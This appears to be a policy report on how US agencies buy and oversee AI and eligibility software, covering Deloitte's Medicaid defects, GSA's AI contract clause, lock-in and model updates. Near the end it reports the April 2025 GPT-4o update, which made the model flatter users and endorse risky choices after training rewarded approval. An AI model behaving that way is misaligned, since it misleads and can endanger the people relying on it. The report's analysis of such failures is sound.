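Deloitte says that it fixes defects at its own expense, while states pay for change requests. This gives each side a financial reason to argue about what counts as a defect. In Florida, a state employee testified that the system had ended some mothers' coverage two months after childbirth, although they were entitled to twelve months. A Deloitte managing director testified that this wasn't a defect, but that the company had fixed it without charge. He then described a separate defect, in which the system failed to load some of the historical data needed to establish coverage after childbirth.

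Beverly Likens lost her coverage in Kentucky in June 2023, partly because a system fault blocked her new application online. The state finished the first phase of the correction ten months later and paid for the work through a change request that cost $522,455 in total. Kentucky officials called the problem a limitation of the system "rather than technical issues", which fits a change request better than a defect. Colorado negotiated harder and got a $5 million credit from Deloitte toward additional work.

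In Tennessee, the maximum for work outside the contract's original scope rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. A spokesperson said the state would not pay to fix a vendor's errors and attributed the increase to modernization and new federal requirements. The total therefore doesn't show how much Tennessee spent on corrections. Federal taxpayers cover most of the bill, because the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of developing Medicaid eligibility systems and 75 percent of the cost of running them.

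Fixing the software may also leave past errors uncorrected. In April 2022, Georgia identified a defect that caused the state to take back too much from some families who had been overpaid food or cash assistance, in some cases their entire benefit. Deloitte deployed a fix in February 2024, but the state needed a formal change request before it could correct the cases already affected. An early report put the number of those cases at more than 25,000.

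### Whether one state's correction reached the others

Deloitte corrects problems state by state. Kenneth Smith, who leads its national human services division, told KFF Health News that a change requested by one state probably has no bearing on other states' systems, because each is custom-built. The National Health Law Program (2024), a legal advocacy group that had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte, argued that this approach lets harm continue in other states. Smith called the group's allegations "without merit".

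Smith is right that a correction written for Kentucky might not work in Texas, but a warning takes much less work than a correction. Deloitte could tell every state that one system had failed to load disability data, and each state could check its own. The company promotes its national experience when it seeks work. In a Michigan bid, it cited similar systems in 31 other states and told officials they would benefit from expertise "drawn from across the nation". A 2017 audit for Rhode Island's governor concluded that Deloitte had not made enough use of its experience in other states.

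States could also have warned one another, but each had an incentive not to, because publicly describing a fault may help its own residents sue. Michigan changed its system in January 2025 to consider all other coverage before approving people for the family planning program, but its spokesperson said the change was "not to correct system errors". An official in another state who read that would have little reason to look for the same problem.

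### The Tennessee ruling

The clearest legal decision came on August 26, 2024, when the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in a class action against the head of TennCare, the state's Medicaid program. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) found that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

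Part of the case concerned people who qualified because they had once received federal disability payments. TennCare's Deloitte-built system, launched in 2019, did not consistently load the data that identified them. Until 2020, staff had to find the data by hand and didn't always do so. TennCare also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number. Its letters went to the wrong address, she didn't reply, and she and her five children lost their coverage shortly before she was due for surgery. TennCare had no way of knowing which other families it had missorted, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

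Deloitte designed, built and maintained the system, but it was not a defendant. Kimberly Hagan, a TennCare official, had the final say on the design and later updates. The court held that the system's errors "are ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes" (quoted in Grusin and Edwards, 2024, *Case Explainer*, a summary from one of the groups that brought the case). The ruling implies that an agency can't defend a wrongful refusal by showing that a vendor's model caused it.

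The court decided ten of fifteen issues at least partly for the claimants and rejected or could not decide the other five. But it also found that the system worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. In her filings, Hagan acknowledged "some design errors" but said TennCare had already addressed the claimants' problems or scheduled them for correction.

The court ordered mediation, with a hearing on remedies to follow if it failed (Tennessee Justice Center, *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*). Deloitte kept the work; its Tennessee contract had grown from $823 million to $1.12 billion by July 2026, and its latest Michigan contract runs until 2030. In October 2025, a group of senators opened an inquiry into Deloitte and other eligibility contractors (Pradhan and Liss, 2025, *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems*). The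 2025 federal tax and spending law requires states to make large changes to their eligibility systems. Noon's refusal came more than a year after the Tennessee ruling.

### Provider and deployer duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns more of these duties in advance. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits is generally "high-risk", a category with strict requirements.

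A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and give deployers instructions. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

The Act also requires a deployer with reason to think a system poses a risk to suspend it and tell both the provider and the national regulator. A provider that learns its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or disable it and inform the deployers. Under such rules, the first state to discover that a contractor's system was losing disability data would have had to report the problem, and the contractor would have had to tell the other states using that system. The parties would probably have disputed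 whether each state's customized version counted as the same system.

General-purpose models complicate this division. If an agency decides benefit claims with a chatbot that its supplier did not intend for high-risk work, the agency can become the provider, with the provider's duties. The original supplier must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A supplier could therefore limit its duties by adding a sentence to its terms, although developers of general-purpose models must separately give technical information to those who build systems on them.

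Those duties for model developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. The EU's division of responsibility for benefit decisions has therefore mostly not taken effect, and there is no record of how well it works.

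### Assigning responsibility for one use

In the case of the woman with back pay, an American agency could settle most of these questions before it uses the model. It should name one official to follow a fault from the first complaint to the last corrected case. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* describes a possible starting point. For every proposed use, GSA assigns a member of its AI safety team as steward, who summarizes the proposal and presents it to the team. The steward could stay in that role once the system is running.

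The largest gap is in the duty to warn other agencies. OMB's memoranda make each agency responsible for its own uses, but they don't clearly require an agency that finds a fault to tell the rest. GSA's new clause requires contractors to report certain harmful changes, but this may not cover a fault present from the start. GSA is best placed to send warnings because it knows who ordered the model and can require the vendor to answer. It would miss agencies that get the model through a cloud account or another company's software, so the vendor should have to notify those agencies.

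Agencies would ignore warnings if they received too many, so the duty to warn could be limited to faults that an agency can reproduce and that could affect people's rights or safety. The agency shouldn't have to prove the cause first, because another agency's results may reveal it.

The table shows which party is responsible for each main task in the rent example. "Existing" means current law, policy or contract rules already point to that party, and "proposed" means the duty would be new.

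| Task | Who is responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusal and correct it | Ordering agency, through its caseworkers and appeals office | Existing |
| Test the model on the agency's own payslips before use | Ordering agency | Existing for high-impact uses |
| Accept the security risk | Ordering agency's authorizing official | Existing |
| Find the cause of the error | The use's steward, with help from the integrator and developer | Proposed |
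| Correct the prompt or application | Integrator | Existing if its contract covers the fault |
| Correct the model | Developer | Existing if the seller's contract covers the fault |
| Decide what GSA's common terms require | GSA's contracting officer | Existing |
| Stop the use if the agency can't reduce the risk | Ordering agency | Existing for high-impact uses |
| Find and reopen earlier refusals with the same error | Ordering agency, led by the steward | Proposed |
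| Report a reproducible fault to GSA and the vendor | Ordering agency, led by the steward | Proposed |
| Warn other agencies that use the model | GSA, with the vendor notifying customers GSA can't identify | Proposed |

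## Writing the contract when one agency buys for all

A contract signed before anyone had seen the payslip error determines whether the vendor has to correct it at its own expense. When GSA buys for the whole government, it negotiates the common terms without knowing how each agency will use the model. Each agency later adds its own terms when it places an order, often with little bargaining power.

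### Common terms and individual orders

GSA's contract sets terms that can be the same for every agency, such as the discount, the license, the rules for handling government data and the grounds for ending the contract. An agency's order sets the quantity, the dates and any requirements specific to its work. The agency could use its order to ask for a lower price, a training schedule or a monthly accuracy report, but it can't rewrite the terms GSA negotiated. Some agencies add a blanket purchase agreement between GSA's contract and their orders, which settles the terms of repeated orders in advance. A department could use one to set testing requirements once for all its bureaus.

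Vendors also bring their own standard terms, which GSA calls commercial supplier agreements. These include terms of service shown on screen when someone installs a product or registers for a service, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, by GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026). A dispute over one model can therefore involve three documents by three organizations.

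OMB told agencies in July 2025 to buy more through GSA. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) summarizes OMB's advice that central purchasing suits simple needs that are easy to standardize, don't depend on an agency's mission and require little involvement from the agency. Using a chatbot to draft emails fits that description, but using the same chatbot to read payslips for a housing program doesn't. An agency that buys access once for both purposes will probably get terms that suit the emails.

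### Problems in 13 AI acquisitions

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at VA and two at GSA. It analyzed 44 contracts and agreements that these agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at the four agencies and the Commerce Department. GAO grouped the most common difficulties into six areas, and all five agencies reported problems in every area.

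| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to technical experts | VA struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor for a tool that helps assess benefit claims |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) couldn't share an AI model's damage assessments with federal and state partners |
| Slow procurement | Senior VA officials said that ordinary contracts can take two years to award |
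| Requirements and contract terms | Early contracts for Maven, a military imagery program, lacked terms for holding vendors to their deliverables |
| Testing before and after the award | Federal standards officials said that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet |
| Price and total cost | The Army rejected a license proposal of about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year |

FEMA's other acquisition in the sample is the clearest example of what an agency can lose by using a shared contract. FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from disasters. Awarding a new contract would have made it miss key deadlines, so it ordered through GSA's Schedule. The existing contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials told GAO they couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the tool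 by February 2026.

The vendor of GSA's software for tracking building maintenance included a customer service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. An agency can get new capabilities quickly this way, but it has no requirements to measure them against. GAO warned that buying AI without AI-specific terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and of a model becoming less reliable over time.

The Defense Department's Maven program analyzes images to identify potential targets for people to assess. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Program officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliverables their development method depended on. They have been adding performance requirements to later contracts, which suggests that an agency can recover from a weak first contract if it has the chance to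 write another.

But other agencies may never hear about such lessons. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, because none of their policies required it. FEMA officials noticed that the damage-assessment model was poor at distinguishing between types of dwellings, and told the vendor but didn't document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another year, so colleagues in other regions could have relied on the model without knowing about the problem. VA retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because the improvement it offered didn't justify its cost, but recorded no lessons for its several other acquisitions in the same field.

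OMB wants agencies to share useful contract language through an online repository run by GSA. GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect lessons and submit them, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Officials at every agency said they had to work out AI purchasing on their own and would have liked contract terms that another agency had already tried.

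GAO chose the 13 cases for their variety, so they can't show how common these problems are across the government. Only four involved generative AI. The contracts also predate OMB's 2025 purchasing rules and the OneGov discounts, so they are better evidence of why agencies needed standard terms than of whether the new terms work.

### Three versions of a standard clause

GSA was already drafting a standard clause for its acquisition regulation (GSAR 552.239-7001). It circulated an early draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and another on March 6. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was to go into every GSA contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Companies objected to that broad scope, a ban on foreign AI components and an unlimited license for the government, according to Jenner & Block's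 *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* (2026). They also disliked GSA's informal rulemaking process. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17, this time with a formal notice in the Federal Register, and received more than 75 comments. In late September, it issued the final text as a class deviation, an authorized departure from its regulations for a whole class of contracts. GSA's contracting officers could use the text immediately and had to include it in new solicitations from October 19. The deviation remains in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking.

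The clause may not cover every model an agency uses. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, but GSA's rules require them to give the contractor something of value in return if they do. GSA planned to put it into the Schedule's standard terms on November 6, and the law firm Jones Walker (2026) expected contractors to have 60 days to accept it. OpenAI's current discount began on October 1, before the clause became mandatory. The deviation applies only to GSA's own contracting, so an agency that buys a model directly, as the Department of Health and Human Services did with Claude, has to negotiate similar protection itself.

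The final clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a "material feature" and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It covers chatbots, AI agents and office software with a language model built in. GSA's unrequested chatbot would be a hard case, because the parties could disagree about whether a help feature is a material part of maintenance software. The clause would not have covered Maven or FEMA's damage assessments, because both rely on computer vision.

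Some of the most important changes came between the June draft and the final text, as Will reported.

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors covered | Determined by role, such as developer or integrator | Only those that handle government data |
| Choosing AI subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Political content | Ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
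| Suspending use | Until the vendor has dealt with performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | A percentage for each contracting officer to fill in | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

### The license and the vendor's own rules

The March draft would have given the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft appeared soon after the government's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful purposes". GSA removed the license in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

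There is a reasonable argument for such a license when many agencies share a model. Without it, an unelected vendor could halt the same function at a dozen agencies by changing its usage policy. But the vendor may know that its model is unreliable at a particular task, and a ban on using it for automated benefit decisions, for example, may protect claimants better than an agency's own review.

The final clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, company policies or click-through agreements. Without the license, however, a vendor's restriction on how customers use the model may not conflict with the clause, and would then probably still apply. Before it builds anything, an agency should therefore get written confirmation that its intended use of the model is allowed.

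Giving the clause priority was controversial. For about a decade, GSA had tried to match the terms on which companies sell software commercially, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. The trade association ACT (2026) asked GSA to preserve those terms and to vary the requirements with the amount and sensitivity of the data. The final clause partly meets the first request, because it overrides only the terms that conflict with it.

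### Who owns the data

The clause defines government data to include both what officials enter into a model and what the model produces. The law firm Venable (2026) thought the June definition was much broader than one might expect. Vendors worried about losing rights to their own material, so GSA expanded an exception for "background data", meaning content that existed before the contract or that the company developed independently of it. For example, if an integrator's application quotes from the integrator's own guide to housing rules, the integrator still owns the guide.

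The clause's "government usage context" category protects records of AI use that could reveal what an agency is doing. The number of queries from an enforcement office, for example, could show that it was preparing a large operation. The category resembles a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Tillipman was "obviously thrilled" with the clearer definition, though she thought much work remained. Companies that host or maintain the model may access government data only as needed to perform the contract.

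### Duties that may not reach the developer

A flowdown is a term that the main contractor must impose on its subcontractors. Under OneGov, the main contractor is often a reseller, so the company that built the model may be bound only by the terms the reseller passes on. The main contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

Contractors complained that the June draft placed duties on companies that merely published a model. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the requirements for developers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) "unworkable" (PSC 2026). Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that principle. GSA also stopped requiring contractors to pass down foreign-control rules for fully open models, whose developers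 publish their code and training data as well as the parameters. Models released with only their parameters don't get this exemption, and few developers publish their training data.

Nvidia's principle works well for privacy, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but less well for accuracy. In VA's cybersecurity product, Amazon's cloud service ran Anthropic's model for another company. If a developer in that position never handles the government's data, the clause may cover the cloud host but not the developer, even though only the developer can retrain the model. The main contractor would still be responsible for implementing the clause but would need a separate agreement with the developer to get a fault corrected.

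### Suspension and the 25 percent cap

An agency needs to be able to stop using a model without breaking its contract, because OMB's rules may require it to stop a high-impact use. The final clause lets "the Government" suspend use at any time. Under a shared contract, each agency's order should also name the official who can suspend its use, so that a problem with payslips at a housing agency doesn't interrupt another agency's work.

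If the government ends an order because the contractor failed to perform, the contractor can owe some of the cost of decommissioning the model. The March draft did not limit this liability. The June draft left the percentage limit to the contracting officer, as the law firm PilieroMazza noted, and the final text sets it at 25 percent of the affected order.

The limit gives a vendor more certainty, but it lets the agency recover almost nothing when the price is very low. On an order worth $400,000, the agency could recover up to $100,000. If the clause applied to an order for Gemini at $0.47, the agency could recover at most about 12 cents, even if it had to rebuild an application. Usage-based orders are larger, though the parties might disagree about whether an order's value means what the agency has spent or what it planned to spend.

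### Objections after the final text

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that the June draft's broad wording could discourage AI adoption. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* suggested that companies might leave the federal market or build expensive government-only versions. The largest vendors don't seem to have left. Anthropic's new OneGov agreement came eight days after the clause took effect. Smaller companies may find it harder to stay because they must spread the cost of complying over fewer sales.

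The longest argument was over "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order that limits which language models agencies may buy. Tillipman considered the requirement unworkable technically and contractually. GSA removed most of it, but contractors must still provide related documentation on request, and the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She feared officials could use it to reject a vendor over content they dislike.

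Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final version a better balance than the drafts, but thought the clause still left a little room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". That concern is more serious for a shared model, because if the vendor responded by changing the model for all its government customers, one official's preference could affect the answers that every agency gets.

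### Low prices and lock-in

Customers are locked in when switching vendors would cost so much that they stay even if another product is better or cheaper. Suppose a housing agency expects to run a program for two more years, and switching to another model would cost it $600,000 to rewrite prompts, repeat tests and retrain staff. Its current vendor could charge up to $300,000 a year more than a rival before the agency would save money by switching. An introductory price of $1 probably makes lock-in worse, because staff have no financial reason to limit how much work they build around the tool.

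The timing of the offers can also weaken an agency's position. OpenAI changed from a flat fee to usage-based pricing in the same month that Anthropic's and Google's low-price agreements were due to expire (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). An agency that disliked OpenAI's new price couldn't be sure what the alternatives would cost a month later.

A percentage discount also doesn't fix the price unless the contract limits the list price. If a model's list price is $10 per million tokens, an agency with a 50 percent discount pays $5. If the vendor replaces it with a model that lists at $16, the agency pays $8. GSA officials told GAO that new versions often cost much more, which is one reason they test whether the improvement is worth the money. Army officials also told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the cost of the computing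 infrastructure it needs afterward.

OMB's remedy is to ask vendors for clear prices, help with transferring knowledge, and the ability to move data and models elsewhere. These terms are worth having, but switching still takes work. An agency's exported prompts may work differently on another model, so it has to repeat its tests. USAi makes it easier to switch between companies' models, but an agency that relies on it then depends on GSA's platform.

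One senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the early 2000s, when several search engines competed before Google dominated, and advised against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. That is a good reason to prefer short commitments. The current OneGov agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic fit this advice fairly well because they have no minimum purchase. An agency should still estimate its cost of leaving before each renewal.

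### Agreements outside the procurement rules

Congress lets some agencies sign "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the ordinary federal procurement rules. The Defense Department can use them for research, prototypes and the production that follows. In July 2025, it awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies. The Air Force took another unusual route, working through a nonprofit intermediary to develop a chatbot similar to ChatGPT.

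These agreements can be faster and more flexible about intellectual property and accounting, which is why companies that rarely sell to the government like them. But the agreements don't always include standard protections, so officials have to decide which ones they need and negotiate them. Earlier GAO work found that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency, but OMB advises that contracts for high-impact AI may need more transparency than usual.

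This kind of agreement can make sense for a prototype that affects nobody outside the agency. The risk comes when the prototype works and staff start to rely on it. The agency should negotiate full terms for testing, data and withdrawal before it awards the production agreement, while it can still choose another supplier.

### The EU's model clauses

Public buyers in the European Union can use voluntary model contractual clauses for AI. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. One version covers high-risk systems under the AI Act, and a lighter one covers other systems. A buyer attaches the clauses to its main contract and fills in annexes describing the system's intended purpose, its data and the accuracy it must achieve.

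The high-risk version turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises from the supplier to the buyer, including promises to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and correct a system that doesn't comply. The supplier must also help the buyer explain to people how the system contributed to decisions about them. That help would benefit the woman with back pay more than most of GSA's clause, which protects the government's data more thoroughly than it protects claimants.

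GSA's approach has other strengths. Its clause is mandatory in new GSA contracts for language models, while the EU's model clauses are optional for European agencies. They also leave payment, liability and most general intellectual property questions to the main contract, so a buyer still has to negotiate what happens financially when a supplier fails. A clause that works well for a custom-built system may also be hard to get from a company that sells the same general-purpose model to everyone. A contract could combine the two approaches, with central terms for data and remedies and a shorter annex for each high-risk use.

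### Terms to add for a high-impact use

An ordering agency could draft such an annex now. The table applies it to the rent example and shows which problem each term would address.

| Term | In the rent example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The developer confirms that the agency may use the model to summarize income documents | A vendor's policy that forbids the use |
| Accuracy | The system misreads no more payslips than experienced staff do, with back pay counted separately | Maven's missing requirements |
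| Tests after the award | The agency can repeat its test with payslips the vendor has not seen | FEMA's planning tool |
| Defects | If the system misses the accuracy target, the integrator corrects it for free and helps find earlier errors | Deloitte's paid change requests |
| Sharing outputs | The agency can give summaries to claimants, courts, auditors and other agencies | FEMA's damage assessments |
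| New features | The vendor gets written approval before it turns on another AI function | GSA's unrequested chatbot |
| Reporting faults | The agency can send its test results to GSA and other users | States that didn't warn one another |
| Leaving | The agency can export its prompts, logs and test results, and the contract limits price increases | Lock-in |

Most of these terms belong in the integrator's contract. A developer that sells discounted access to the whole government is unlikely to guarantee accuracy on one agency's payslips. The integrator, not the developer, controls the prompt, and it may be able to change models if the first one can't meet the target. But the integrator will need the developer's cooperation for some promises, so the agency should ask to see their agreement. The order should also cover notice of model updates and access for auditors where GSA's terms are too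 general.

The integrator will charge more for accepting these risks. The extra charge would be a waste for a tool that tidies up emails, but it is easier to justify where a mistake could make somebody lose their home. The agency could also hold back part of the integrator's fee until the system has passed its test after six months of real use. This would give the integrator a stronger reason to fix errors than a liability limit based on a very small order.

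Small agencies may not have anyone who can write such terms. GSA could publish the annex with blanks for the use, the document types and the accuracy target, and revise it as agencies report problems. An agency would then need a technical expert only to fill in the blanks, which is much less work than what GAO found agencies struggling to do on their own.

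## Managing updates to the model

An agency can write an accuracy target into its contract, but the model will keep changing after signing. The housing agency might test and approve its payslip reader in March and be running a different version by June under the same product name and order. If many agencies share the model, the change may reach all of them on the same day.

### What can change under the same name

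Retraining a model changes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Several other parts of the product also affect the answers. Version pinning, which keeps a system on one version until the user chooses to move, protects an agency from only some of the changes to the weights and these other parts.

| Part that changes | Possible effect on the payslip reader | Does pinning stop it? |
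|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model treats back pay differently | Yes |
| Default version | The name in the agency's software starts to refer to a newer model | Yes |
| System instructions, which the vendor adds before each request | An instruction to be brief makes summaries leave out the pay period | Usually not |
| Safety filters, separate programs that block some requests or answers | A stricter filter rejects payslips that show bank details | Usually not |
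| Connected tools | A new document reader merges two columns of figures | No |
| Servers and software that run the model | A configuration error garbles some answers | No |

Changing only a model's instructions can greatly alter its answers. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system instructions. Server faults can also make a model seem worse. Anthropic found that three infrastructure bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. Customers who had pinned the model version would still have received some bad answers, even though the weights were correct.

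### Pinning and retirement dates

Programmers usually pin a model to one version by requesting its full dated name through the API, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" for the version released in September 2025. Staff who use a chat window generally can't do this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, and restored it for paying customers only after they complained. When a model is built into office software, the software company normally chooses the version.

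Pinning also ends when the developer retires the version. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on the new GSA clause, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire the dated Sonnet version on November 30, about 14 months after its release. Customers had 61 days to move to Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals service, which customers use to test models, to shut down on November 30. An agency that relied on Evals would have had to rebuild its tests while also finding time to run them.

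Cloud hosts set their own retirement dates for models, which may be later than the developer's. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5, the version NASA named for its two chatbots, from its own service in October 2025. NASA may still have had access through a cloud host, but an overseer could not tell from NASA's inventory how long that access would last. A register that records the model version should therefore also record when the service the agency uses will retire it.

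### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

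The new version looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no figures to support their impression. The company released the update and later said this had been "the wrong call".

Users learned about the problem mainly from the model's answers. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did little to announce the update, and its release notes gave few details. Over the weekend, people posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and supporting a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

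The change affected ChatGPT, but developers who had pinned an earlier dated version through the API kept that version. It came a few months before GSA's first $1 offer, when far fewer federal staff had access than do now. A similar change today could affect benefit decisions in ways that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. A model that reads a payslip correctly when asked a neutral question might wrongly agree with a caseworker who asks, "This income is too high, isn't it?" An agency should therefore include test cases in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

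OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates. Both promises help, but a vendor can test only for problems it has thought of, and an agency that knows how its caseworkers phrase questions may think of others.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024 is the clearest example of a vendor's update bypassing customers' own precautions, although it involved conventional security software. The company's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection rules that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices.

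The Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public that day, and emergency call lines failed in parts of Alaska. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Technicians often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. Six days later, about 97 percent of the affected software was running again.

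CrowdStrike's technical review traced the crash to a new type of rule that could use 21 inputs, when the Falcon program supplied only 20. Earlier rules of that type worked because they did not use the last input. One of the July 19 rules did, which made the program read memory it should not have touched. The tool that checked new rules had passed the file because it, too, was written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike trusted that tool and its earlier successful releases, and sent the file to everyone without first trying it on a small group of customers.

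As a precaution, many customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest release, so that other organizations would encounter any fault first. But that setting controlled only the main program. CrowdStrike delivered detection rules separately and sent them to all customers at once, because rules that arrive late are less useful against new attacks. Customers who had chosen to stay two versions behind therefore crashed too. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the rules in stages and letting customers control when they receive them.

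An agency that pins an AI model to one version may not know that the pin doesn't cover the safety filter, which the vendor may want to update for every customer within hours of learning about a new attack. The agency should ask which parts of the product the vendor can change without its permission, and whether the vendor releases those changes in stages.

Releasing an update in stages works best for faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines almost immediately, so an hour's trial on a few thousand of them would probably have revealed the fault. OpenAI needed about two days to recognize the sycophancy in its update, even though a huge number of people were using the product. If an update made a model misread slightly more payslips, an agency might not notice for months, because most of the answers would still be right.

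### Notice under GSA's clause

Under GSA's final clause, the contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or behavioral constraints, or makes the model less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava points out, so notice can arrive after the new version is in use.

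The June draft would also have required contractors to give at least 30 days' written notice before material changes such as switching providers, reducing data protection or modifying the model to comply with a foreign government's requirement, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). The March draft had set the same period for adding or materially changing a service provider (Holland & Knight, 2026). Zava and Will both describe the final notice terms without mentioning advance notice, so the final text appears to omit it.

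Before replacing or discontinuing a model, a contractor must still make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. PilieroMazza reported the same periods in the June draft. This gives agencies some warning of a replacement, but "reasonable efforts" doesn't guarantee the overlap. The requirement may also not cover a change to a filter or system instruction, because the vendor may not consider that a new version.

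If another company controls the retirement, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. The contractor must also make best efforts to provide the new version as soon as it is available. If an agency had been notified of the Sonnet retirement this way, the notice could have arrived on October 7. If access to the new version began that day, a 30-day evaluation would have ended on November 6, leaving 24 days to correct prompts, repeat failed tests and switch.

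The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that most contractors integrate or use models they don't control, so many will depend on such notices. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that small firms might struggle to keep up with notices when their AI platform changes frequently. Parker Poe advises contractors to negotiate their own right to advance notice from model providers, which would also help the agencies they serve.

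The contractor is the first to judge whether a change is material, because the seven days don't begin until it identifies the change. GSA added a definition of "material change" in June, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) considered the wording too absolute and asked for a standard based on risk. But a contractor can judge risk only if it knows how agencies use the model. For example, a change in how the model rounds figures may look trivial to a developer, but it could put a family just over an income limit.

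The clause also does not seem to guarantee that notice will reach every affected agency. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* says the June draft required advance notice to the contracting officer. According to Will, the final version requires the contractor to tell "the government". A contractor could therefore tell only GSA's contracting officer, or only one agency's, and consider the requirement met. That officer may have no list of the other agencies using the model.

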